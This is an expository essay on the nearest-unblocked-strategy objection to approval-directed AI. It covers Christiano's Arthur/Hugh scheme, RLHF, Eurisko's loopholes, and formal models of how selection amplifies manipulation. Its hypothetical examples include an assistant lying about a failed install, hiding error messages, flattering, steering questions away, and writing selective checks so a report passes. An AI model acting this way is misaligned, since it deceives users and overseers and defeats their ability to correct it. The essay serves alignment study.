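# The nearest-unblocked-strategy objection to approximately non-manipulative AI

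## Approval as an AI's target, and what a small rate of manipulation means

Approval-directed AI is an approach to AI safety in which a system takes the actions a human overseer would approve of, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. In some versions, the overseer is a group of people or another AI. The overseer's judgment is the design's only safeguard, and manipulation corrupts it. Developers can train against manipulation, but they are unlikely to remove all of it. The nearest-unblocked-strategy objection, due to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that the remainder will not stay small, because strong optimization for approval pushes behavior toward whatever forms of manipulation the developers failed to penalize. The main reply is that AI systems that learn their behavior do not search for gaps in their own constraints.

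### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the approval-directed procedure in December 2014. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, on the reference site Arbital, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, Arthur estimates how good Hugh would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

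The scheme is useful because Hugh actually rates things only occasionally, if at all. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than a real one could, with help from assistants and powerful computers. He can also rate the small steps of Arthur's reasoning, not just the final choice. Christiano also hoped that early systems would help Hugh become a better overseer of the more capable systems that followed.

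Chess shows how seeking approval differs from pursuing a goal. A machine that aims to win plays the winning move, whether or not anyone can understand why it works. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would rate highest, so Arthur never plays a brilliant sacrifice that Hugh would still think foolish after hours of study. Roughly, the weaker of the two players limits how good any single decision can be. In return, Hugh gets a milder kind of failure. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the error, because a correction would interfere with the goal. But if Hugh is just apathetic and rates proposals superficially, Christiano argued, Arthur will do a lackadaisical job and somebody will soon notice.

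Even without manipulation, the action with the highest expected rating can differ from the one Hugh would want, so Hugh needs a sensible rule for rating actions. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives despite the risk. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to mark down any crossing made without knowing that the bridge is safe, and to rate a disastrous crossing far below needless caution.

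### Why approval invites manipulation

A rating can rise either because the action gets better or because the rater becomes worse informed about it. An AI that reports a failed task as a success has done nothing useful, but an overseer who believes the report will rate it well.

Arthur has some protection against this. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, gives a comparison from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent built to maximize the evaluation a human will eventually give has a reason to deceive or brainwash that human. An approval-directed agent submits its plans to the human as he is now. The present Hugh disapproves of the plan "brainwash Hugh", so Arthur drops it, even though the brainwashed Hugh would have approved of it.

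That works for manipulation Hugh would recognize in the plan, but it does less about manipulation he would miss. No person can inspect the billions of plans that a capable AI would consider, so, as Byrnes points out, a learned substitute for Hugh has to evaluate them, and its judgments may differ from his. Hugh himself can also be wrong. The Arbital essay concedes that he might give a high rating to an action he does not understand, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find such actions and take them. Christiano's answer was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would not set out to exploit Hugh's errors.

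### What counts as manipulation

Not every influence on an overseer is objectionable. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence directed at changing someone's beliefs or behavior, and manipulation as a harmful subset of it. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Coercion differs from both because it forcibly restricts the person's choices, and it can leave their ability to reason intact.

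This definition requires the manipulator to act deliberately, which is an awkward thing to say of a trained model, and the objection does not depend on it. If a reply leaves the overseer misinformed and earns a higher rating as a result, training will reinforce it whether or not anything inside the model resembles an intention. A better definition of manipulation is influencing someone by distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed judgment.

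It can take many forms, or channels. Four of them are enough to follow the argument:

- Lying. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, imagine an AI that manages someone's assets and assures the owner that they are gaining value when they are not.
- Omission. In another of their examples an AI assistant installs software, the installation fails, and the assistant redirects the error messages to a place where the user will not see them. Every statement on the screen is true.
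- Flattery. A user submits a weak business plan and the AI praises it. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, concluded that human preference judgments partly favor such answers, which gives training a reason to produce them.
- Steering. An overseer is about to ask how the AI chose its test cases, and the AI offers a detailed and quite accurate discussion of the charts instead.

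In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled line between good counsel and manipulation. True information changes what people want. A good teacher cares what the pupil ends up believing and plans the lesson accordingly, so a ban on trying to influence beliefs would rule out teaching. Byrnes also observes that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they do not. Some cases are still clear, such as the hidden error message, but any measured rate of manipulation depends partly on where the person or program doing the counting drew the line.

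### How ratings train a model

Approval shapes present-day AI assistants, though they are not Arthur, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training changes a model's policy, the learned rule that turns a situation into behavior or, for a chatbot, a prompt into a reply. The first chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on the method (Manning) describes three steps. First, developers fine-tune a model on examples of following instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which replies people will prefer. Third, they have the first model write replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely.

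The usual link between scores and preferences is a simple formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two replies, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers the first reply. That chance rises to about 73% if the first reply scores one point higher, and about 88% if it scores two points higher. The formula doesn't include the reason for the preference, so if raters like confident answers, those answers get higher scores whether or not the confidence is justified.

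Lang and colleagues make the problem exact for raters who see only part of what happened. Let $G$ be the true value of a course of action and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value it appears to have from where the rater sits. They define an overestimation error $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and an underestimation error $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. It follows that

$$G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^+ - E^-$$

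Training on ratings pushes up the left-hand side, whether by improving the work, which raises $G$, or by making the rater overestimate it. Lang and colleagues call the second deceptive inflation, and the hidden error message is an example. A policy can also sacrifice some real value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is best by the ratings but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof doesn't establish how large the effect will be in a real assistant, and it assumes that training finds the policy with the best ratings.

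Evidence from actual training is hard to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on ratings and then asked people to judge the answers under time limits of three to ten minutes. Human approval rose by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering setups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely improved. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. The study is now weak evidence, though a failure to replicate one setup does not show that the effect is absent elsewhere.

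Developers have two tools for constraining a policy. The first limits every kind of change, good or bad. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy trained on the reward model's score alone may exploit that model's errors, so developers typically subtract from the score an amount that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The second is a patch, the kind of penalty that Yudkowsky's objection concerns. A patch is a rule, negative reward or filter that developers add to stop one observed kind of bad behavior.

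Suppose an honest report of the failed installation earns 6 points of approval and a report that hides the error earns 9. The developers add a penalty of 5 points for hidden errors, and their detector catches four in five. The expected penalty is 4 points, which lowers the expected score for hiding the error to 5, below the score for the honest report. The penalty lowers the score only for behavior that the detector recognizes.

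Arthur compares expected ratings at the moment of choice, but a trained model doesn't have to compare anything when it writes a reply, because the selection by ratings happened earlier, in training. The model may have learned to be honest, to look for whatever pleases the rater, or to follow a mix of habits that no single description fits.

### What "small" can mean

An AI is approximately non-manipulative if it manipulates its overseer only rarely or mildly. The residual rate is the share of interactions in which it still manipulates the overseer after being trained not to. Very different AIs can have a residual rate of 1%, so a rate that low is less reassuring than it sounds.

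An assistant can have a low average rate of manipulation and still have one channel wholly uncovered. Suppose one assistant manipulates its overseer in 10 conversations out of 1,000, with the lapses scattered over lying, omission, flattery and steering, so that manipulation is rare in every channel. A second assistant never lies, omits or flatters, but steers the overseer away every time a question about its own mistakes is coming. If such questions come up in 10 conversations out of 1,000, this assistant also has a residual rate of 1%, although its rate is 100% on the occasions that matter. In a deployment where such questions come up in 200 conversations out of 1,000, the same model would have a residual rate of 20%.

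"Small" can also refer to severity. An assistant might slightly overstate its confidence in a third of its answers without ever changing a decision the overseer makes. Its residual rate would be high, but the harm from each event would be slight. A count of incidents doesn't measure severity, which is one reason Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how often people change their beliefs or behavior. They found that the first did not consistently predict the second. Their count covers eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The list leaves out flattery and omission, so a model could hide every error message and still score zero.

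The objection is strongest when penalties miss a channel entirely. Manipulation through that channel keeps its full advantage in approval, so further training can select for it. Scattered lapses are less worrying if penalties do reach every channel, because behavior then has no unpenalized channel to shift into. Mild manipulation falls between these cases, because a slight exaggeration that earns slightly more approval could grow in steps too small for a detector to catch.

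### Two predictions

Yudkowsky's side predicts that the residual manipulation grows with capability. A more capable system has more possible actions and a better model of its overseer, and if it uses these to obtain approval, it will find the forms of manipulation that the penalties miss. Commenting on a later essay by Christiano on Arbital, Ryan Carey granted that actions close to acceptable human behavior may well be acceptable too if the AI samples from the sort of things people do. He worried that an AI that optimizes will instead go to extremes that nobody foresaw.

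Christiano's side predicts that the remaining manipulation stays small or shrinks. The later essay *Act based agents* compares the right interpretation of human preferences to a point surrounded by a massive crater of "good enough" ones. An AI with any of these interpretations would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and its remaining errors would be corrected over time. On this view greater capability helps, because an AI that models its overseers better also understands better that they do not want to be manipulated.

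Both sides expect a penalty on lying to reduce lying, so a drop in lying favors neither of them. They make different predictions about the kinds of manipulation that nobody penalized, such as omission, flattery and steering. Yudkowsky's side is right about a model if these increase as its lying decreases, and increase more in stronger models or under heavier training. Christiano's side is right about that model if they decrease along with the lying.

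## The original argument: blocked strategies are replaced by similar ones

Yudkowsky's prediction comes from a more general argument about penalties, which he set out in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Programmers see an AI do something bad and add a penalty for it. The AI then switches to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar option that achieves the same goal without incurring the penalty. His main example is about drugs, so applying the argument to approval requires checking whether each part still holds.

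### One round of patching

The argument concerns an AI with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. At the start of round $i$ the function is $U_i$, and the best option within the AI's reach is $X_i$, which the programmers judge to be bad. They add a penalty term $P_i$, which is strongly negative for the behavior they want to exclude and zero for everything else. The AI settles on a new best option, $X_i^*$, which looks fine. Later the AI becomes more capable and can think of more options. If $A_{i+1}$ is this larger set, the next round looks like this:

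$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i, \qquad X_{i+1} = \underset{x \in A_{i+1}}{\arg\max}\; U_{i+1}(x)$$

The new choice $X_{i+1}$ is the option in the larger set with the highest utility after the patch. If the set now contains an option that has the features that gave $X_i$ high utility but falls just outside $P_i$, that option can outscore $X_i^*$, in which case the programmers need another penalty.

In Yudkowsky's example, the AI's goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When it becomes capable of planning to give people heroin, the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. Further penalties lead it to research an unlisted drug, then to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to plan an advertising campaign. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage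 and all seems well. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

The programmers in this story are fortunate because they see each plan before the AI acts on it, the AI doesn't deceive them, and it lets them change its utility function until the last step. Yudkowsky grants that the story might end harmlessly if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and accepting corrections indefinitely, but he wouldn't want to rely on that. The problem can arise without the AI having any hidden wish to drug people, because blocking its top-ranked option simply promotes the next one. Yudkowsky explained this in an earlier draft, still available on LessWrong, and described it as a source of "patch resistance".

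### The same sequence with approval

Suppose the assistant whose software installation failed has five ways to report the result, and the developers can add a penalty for each of the four manipulative ones. The numbers are invented.

| Report | Approval | Expected penalty once patched | Score once patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the installation succeeded (lying) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Hide the error message (omission) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
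| Praise the user's setup and barely mention the failure (flattery) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Start the next task before the user can ask (steering) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Report the failure plainly | 6 | none | 6 |

With no patches, the lie scores highest. When the developers penalize lying, the report that hides the error message scores highest. When they penalize that too, flattery scores highest, and after they penalize flattery, steering does. The plain report scores highest only after a fourth patch penalizes steering.

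Each step is determined by the net approval advantage, which is the extra approval that a manipulative action earns over the best honest one, minus its expected penalty. For lying, it starts at $10 - 6 = 4$, and the patch lowers it to $4 - 6 = -2$. The patch doesn't change the advantage of omission (3), flattery (2) or steering (1). A developer who measured only lies would record a complete success after the first round.

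If the list of options is fixed, though, the process ends after four patches, one for each channel, and each replacement earns less approval than the behavior before it. The argument therefore depends on the list getting longer. Suppose a more capable assistant can write checks that cover only the components that did install, run them, and report truthfully that every check passed. It leaves the error message in the log, praises nobody, and answers any question. If this report earns 8 points and no penalty applies, its net approval advantage is 2, and the assistant manipulates again.

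Manipulation is also harder to patch than the drug plans were. Yudkowsky's programmers notice every bad plan in time, but an overseer might never learn that the checks were selective. In that case, nobody would write a fifth patch, and the AI would be left with behavior that only looks fine. Displacement, the replacement of a penalized behavior by an unpenalized one with the same effect, would then go unnoticed.

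### When Yudkowsky expects the problem

Yudkowsky expects a penalty to lead to this sequence when the AI is conducting a suitable search, the domain is rich, and nobody has fully specified what is valuable in that domain.

The argument applies most clearly to a consequentialist, an agent that chooses actions for their consequences. If someone blocks an action that leads to its goal, a similar action may lead there too. The argument also applies to other kinds of search if whatever favored the blocked option also favors similar options. Arthur meets this condition because he compares actions by their expected ratings.

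However, Hugh's disapproval blocks some kinds of manipulation in advance, including kinds that nobody has thought to list. The heroin AI had no such safeguard, because its utility function counted happiness and had no term for what the programmers would think of a new drug. Arthur's search can favor only the manipulation that Hugh would miss, which is a much smaller set.

For a trained assistant, the relevant search is training. If developers penalize a reply and continue training, training can select similar replies that the penalty misses. This selection stops if they instead add a filter to a finished model and train no further. A model that looks for gaps by itself would still be a problem, but the main reply to Yudkowsky is that learned agents don't do this.

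A domain is rich when nobody can be sure they have described all the relevant alternatives. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because a programmer who forbids an AI to play in the center can check the other squares and confirm that none of them is strategically almost the same. Free text, which is most of what overseers read, is rich. Even with only ten choices for each word, an assistant could write $10^{20}$ different twenty-word replies. Developers can make the domain smaller by restricting what the assistant may show. An assistant that can display only "installed" or "failed" can still lie, but it can't flatter anyone or change the subject.

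Yudkowsky uses chess to explain the condition about value. Human players can't list all the winning moves, but a chess program can identify a won position exactly, so its programmers don't have to define good play through an endless series of patches. An exact goal is not enough, though, if the program pursues it badly. He gives the example of a very early program that tries to win but plays poorly. If it keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons, banning that move might well lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge.

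Training uses the rating that an overseer actually gives, but the developers want the rating he would give if he were well informed. Approval therefore differs from chess, even though a rating is a definite number. For some tasks, the developers can avoid this difference. Running the newly installed program shows whether it works, and if the score depends on that test, a false claim of success doesn't raise the score. No similar test can establish whether a summary of a long dispute gave its reader a fair impression.

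So how well approval meets the conditions depends on what the model is doing. It meets them best in free conversation about matters the overseer can't check, and hardly at all in a narrow task with a reliable test, even if the same model does both.

### Why not just forbid manipulation?

Yudkowsky argues that "do this, but not in some weird, worthless way" is a simple instruction only for someone who already has human values. People feel that the instruction is simple and that a few examples ought to be enough, so an AI that keeps finding the next bad option can seem perverse.

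He compares "low-value" to "poisonous", a short word for a set of molecules with an extremely complicated boundary. People ignore most of that complexity because they care only whether a substance will harm them. "Low-value" compresses even more complexity. If an AI had the full human concept, one instruction would exclude every bad strategy. Without it, a few patches or labeled examples probably won't capture all the relevant dimensions, and the problem returns whenever the AI gets new options.

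"Manipulative" seems to be the same kind of word. Whether a sentence misleads depends on what the listener already believes and how they will use it. "All the checks passed" is a fair report to an engineer who knows which components the checks cover, but if an unchecked component has failed, it misleads a user who assumes the checks cover everything. A penalty based only on the words can't distinguish these cases.

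But a concept that is complicated to write down can still be easy to explain to someone who already has most of it. A pharmacist asked for nothing poisonous doesn't need a list of poisonous molecules. The argument from complexity is strong against a penalty that programmers write by hand, but weaker against a system that has learned a great deal about people before anyone corrects it. Stuart Armstrong's proposal in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, that an AI should infer the general rule behind its patches, depends on complicated concepts being easy to convey in this way.

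### Legal loopholes and a wargame

Yudkowsky supports the argument with an observation about people. When the law forbids a practice, those who profit from it and expect no punishment as long as they obey the letter of the law very often switch to a similar practice that barely complies. He gives no specific example, and he grants that people are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms.

The analogy shows that the mechanism is possible, since people search for profitable options in a rich domain and legislators can't describe every option in advance. But we can't infer the size of the effect from it. A ban that ends nine-tenths of a harmful practice is still mostly effective, even if the rest moves into a loophole. For an approximately non-manipulative AI, the question is what proportion of the manipulation would remain. Tax avoiders also want the money and know that the legislature would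 object, whereas Christiano's side doubts that training would produce an AI with that attitude to its overseer.

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University, is a more detailed example. A reader commenting on Armstrong's essay proposed it as a real case of an AI that found nearby strategies after a patch. The patches were changes to the rules of a game.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program Eurisko designed fleets for the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron wargame. Players spent a trillion credits on warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 adjustable parameters, and a fleet could contain up to 100 distinct designs. Eurisko altered its fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the results into new design rules. Its fleet started with 20 large ships and ended with 96, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped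 with small missiles. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit on the crew still left enough people to run the ship. The fleet also included a tiny ship that ordinary enemies could not hit. If a battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle effectively started again.

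The organizers responded by prohibiting repairs. Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, from the same year, describes two more of their rule changes. Eurisko had built fighters that could reach the battle on their own, which saved the cost of a carrier, and the organizers banned them. The rules also kept fuel tenders out of the fighting, and Eurisko had used warships as tenders so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers made that exchange slower. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new ones, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Eurisko's new entry won in 1982.

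The broad pattern fits Yudkowsky's argument well. A search in a rich domain found exploits, the rule-makers blocked them, and the same search found others. But the replacements weren't always similar to what they replaced. Most of the ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armor, the reverse of the 1981 design. The more general advice that Eurisko had learned, such as choosing designs that are nearly but not quite extreme, did survive the rule changes. If manipulation behaves like this, a developer who penalizes lying and then watches for half-truths could miss a replacement that doesn't resemble a lie.

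Eurisko is weaker evidence about an AI that its developers have trained to be honest. Its goal was to win, and Lenat was happy for it to win through loopholes. Nobody taught it what the rule-makers had intended or gave it any reason to respect their intentions. Lenat also took a large part in the search: each morning he went through the night's results, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and Eurisko with 40%. After the game's rules changed, he set the program to work again on the same goal, which is closer to retraining a model on an unchanged reward than to correcting its goal.

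In an Alignment Forum entry on Eurisko, Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg describe an incident closer to seeking approval. One of the program's rules of thumb listed itself as the creator of other, useful rules, which would lead Eurisko to use it more often. The rule got credit without doing better work, much as an assistant does when it reports a failed task as a success. They also report that the patching of the wargame ended when the organizers told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered again, and he agreed not to.

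### Does an approval-directed agent maximize?

Christiano commented below the Arbital text that the concern seemed basically sensible, and he took it as a reason to abandon a whole class of designs. He considered an AI that maximizes some objective while avoiding a list of bad solutions "totally doomed", along with any other improvised substitute for what people care about. He argued that if people can't explicitly define what they want, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicitly defined objective. He expected most reasonable researchers to be working on such designs. When these researchers deny that nearest unblocked strategies are a problem, they may only mean that advanced AI systems won't be agents with explicitly represented goals.

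Christiano wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky also had trouble finding a proposition that divided them, but he suggested the claim that the relevant advanced agents will be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Yudkowsky thought they would. He supposed that Christiano would say no because approval agents don't fit that description, but he bet that they would fit it once someone spelled out the architecture in more detail. He also promised to state in the article that the problem arises from consequentialism or from maximizing over a rich domain.

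Christiano's description of Arthur supports Yudkowsky's bet, because choosing the action with the highest expected rating is maximizing. This is consistent with Christiano's comment, which was about maximizing something explicitly defined. Nobody has written down a definition of Hugh's considered judgment, so Arthur can maximize without using the design Christiano rejected.

The danger then depends largely on how many actions Arthur compares. The best of five ordinary suggestions is unlikely to mislead Hugh in an unusual way, but the best of billions may well be one he has misjudged. The exchange did not address the mathematical question of how quickly the danger grows between these extremes.

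Yudkowsky returned to the subject of approval in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), his critique of a plan to build capable systems out of many weaker agents. He imagined human raters with an IQ of 90 and one day to work, and a system much smarter than they are. If developers train that system to get high approval ratings from the raters, he would by default expect it to "hack" them, because people are not secure systems. He contrasted this with exact imitation, in which a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. The same isn't true of a learner that maximizes that person's approval.

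He thinks part of the trouble is that developers can easily train for a property X but not for "X and only X". They can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to establish that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit a hidden radio signal. Similarly, developers can easily test whether an overseer likes a report. They also want the report not to mislead the overseer, but his liking it is no evidence of that if he can't tell when a report is misleading.

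Christiano agreed that this was a real difficulty and that perfect imitation wasn't a plausible way around it. He proposed having a smarter agent oversee a weaker one, with insight into the weaker agent's thinking so that it could recognize when an action had been optimized for a bad side effect. He also proposed using methods for finding the situations in which the weaker agent is most likely to behave badly. He said both problems were hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

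The disagreement is more precise in this exchange than in the earlier one. Yudkowsky's prediction is about raters much less capable than the system they rate. Christiano accepts that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimization, and his plan is for the overseer to stay ahead of the system at every stage. A test in which a strong model learns to please much weaker raters provides direct evidence about Yudkowsky's prediction but less evidence about Christiano's plan.

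### Permitted categories

Yudkowsky worried that developers have a short-term incentive to make today's system stop showing visible problems, and that such fixes won't make a much more capable successor safe. In the Arbital text, he recommends limiting an AI to conservative categories of strategies and goals that people have actively permitted, instead of letting it do anything they haven't banned.

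The advantage of permitting listed actions over banning them is clearest when the AI gains new options. Let $A$ be everything the AI could do, $B$ the list of bans and $W$ the list of permitted actions. Under bans, the AI can do anything in $A \setminus B$, the options in $A$ that are not in $B$, and this set grows with every new option that nobody foresaw. If the AI may take only permitted actions, it is limited to $A \cap W$, the options in both sets, which can never be larger than $W$. For example, an assistant that may only display the installer's final status and the complete error log can't report a selective set of checks, even though its developers never imagined that it might.

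That assistant also can't explain the error to a user who doesn't understand the log. If the developers add "explain the error in plain language" to the permitted list, they allow many possible explanations, some of them misleading, and a search for the one that wins the most approval can still select a misleading one. To prevent this, they need categories so narrow that even the most misleading permitted report does no harm. That may be practical for installation messages, but for advice, teaching or summaries of research it would remove most of what makes the assistant useful.

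## Formal models of how selection for approval changes a small rate

Simple probability models can estimate how quickly the danger of manipulation grows as selection gets stronger. In these models, selection for approval can raise a 0.1% rate of manipulation above 50%, leave it almost unchanged or remove it, depending mainly on how much manipulation increases approval. The rates and scores in the worked examples are invented.

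### Choosing the best of n replies

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes $n$ replies to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose a share $e$ of the model's replies is manipulative, and these always score higher than the honest ones. The user then gets an honest reply only if all $n$ replies are honest, so

$$P(\text{manipulative}) = 1 - (1-e)^n$$

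If $e$ is 0.1%, the user gets a manipulative reply about 1% of the time at $n = 10$, 9.5% at $n = 100$ and 63% at $n = 1{,}000$, even though the model is the same in all three cases.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that manipulative replies always outscore the others. If scores are instead normally distributed and manipulative replies average only half a standard deviation higher, the same 0.1% share gives a manipulation rate of about 0.20% at $n = 10$, 0.32% at $n = 100$ and 0.45% at $n = 1{,}000$. Selection still increases manipulation, but so slowly that reaching 50% would take more than $10^{40}$ replies.

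Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, studied the same problem for a company's AI that chooses among commercial strategies, such as ways of pricing insurance. A small share $\eta$ of the strategies would lead to fines or boycotts if people found out about them, and the AI's profit estimates ignore that cost. If $p_U$ is the probability that the AI picks one of these unethical strategies, the effect of the selection is the odds ratio

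$$\Upsilon = \frac{p_U}{1-p_U} \div \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

For example, if 5% of the strategies are unethical and $\Upsilon$ is 10, the AI picks an unethical one about 35% of the time. When estimated profits follow a normal distribution, any systematic advantage for unethical strategies makes $p_U$ approach 1 as the number of strategies grows. Judging by the $10^{40}$ figure, a real system may never get near that limit.

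The limit itself is lower under some fat-tailed distributions, where extreme values are much more common. The top strategy then wins mostly by luck, so a modest advantage matters less. In one of Beale and colleagues' cases, the profits of unethical strategies vary 50% more than those of ethical ones, and $\Upsilon$ levels off at about 17. A starting share of 0.1% would then level off at about 1.7%.

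Developers can't easily escape the problem by making $\eta$ vanishingly small. Beale and colleagues think that someone could presumably tweak any ethical strategy to make it slightly more profitable and unethical, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about nearby strategies. They also suggest that inspectors look first at the top of the ranking, because selection concentrates bad strategies there. For an assistant, that means reading the replies with the highest approval instead of a random sample.

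Manipulative replies can also win if they score worse on average, provided that their scores vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyzed this for correct and incorrect answers, but the mathematics works for any two classes of reply. Let honest scores have mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and manipulative scores $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$. If $\mu_h > \mu_m$ but $\sigma_m > \sigma_h$, the best manipulative score catches up with the best honest one at roughly

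$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_h-\mu_m)^2}{2(\sigma_m-\sigma_h)^2}\right)$$

If honest replies score one point higher on average, $n^\star$ is about 260 when the standard deviations differ by 0.3 points and about 7 when they differ by 0.5. The formula ignores how rare the bad replies are, so for a rare behavior the crossover would come later. Still, a developer who tests a small $n$ and sees honesty improve can't assume the improvement will continue. Yano and colleagues propose stopping early by fitting two bell curves to the scores and treating the one with the higher average as correct. That wouldn't help if manipulative replies score higher on average, because the method would treat them as correct.

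### Training with a penalty for moving away from the start

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the trained one and $r$ is the approval score after any patches. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the trained policy's replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become. A smaller $b$ means a weaker penalty, so $1/b$ measures the optimization pressure.

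The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/b}$$

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this solution is unique. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus $b$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, which is zero only when the two policies are identical. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects the formula, which predates language models, to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007.

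If all honest replies to a prompt score the same, and $A$ is the net approval advantage of a manipulative reply, the formula becomes

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{A/b}$$

The odds are those of the manipulative reply against the honest one. The sign of $A$ determines whether training makes manipulation more or less common, and $1/b$ determines how large the change is.

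Suppose a model starts out honest in 99% of its replies. It lies in 0.6%, omits something important in 0.3% and steers the overseer away from a question in 0.1%. Each of these three channels of manipulation has a net approval advantage of 1 point, so a rater would prefer the manipulative reply to the honest one about 73% of the time. Blocking a channel means penalizing it so heavily that almost none of it remains.

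| Pressure and patches | Honest | Lying | Omission | Steering | All manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1% |
| $1/b = 5$, nothing blocked | 40% | 36% | 18% | 6% | 60% |
| $1/b = 5$, lying blocked | 63% | 0% | 28% | 9% | 37% |
| $1/b = 5$, lying and omission blocked | 87% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| $1/b = 8$, lying and omission blocked | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |

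At $1/b = 5$, each channel's odds relative to honesty rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Blocking lying reduces total manipulation from 60% to 37%, but some manipulation shifts to the other channels. Of the 36 percentage points that lying loses, honesty gains 23, omission 10 and steering 3.

With two channels blocked, increasing the pressure to 8 raises total manipulation to 75%, all of it steering. Blocking the two channels removes nine-tenths of the original manipulation, but it raises the pressure needed for manipulation to reach 50% only from about 4.6 to about 6.9. In general, each tenfold reduction in the starting manipulation raises that threshold by $\ln(10)/A$, which is 2.3 here.

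If the developers learn to recognize steering and give it an expected penalty of 1.5 points, its net approval advantage falls from 1 to −0.5. With the other two channels still blocked, the rate of steering falls from 0.1% before training to 0.008% at $1/b = 5$ and 0.002% at $1/b = 8$, so more pressure now makes the model more honest. The growth in the first example came from leaving open one channel with a positive net approval advantage, even though that channel started out as the rarest.

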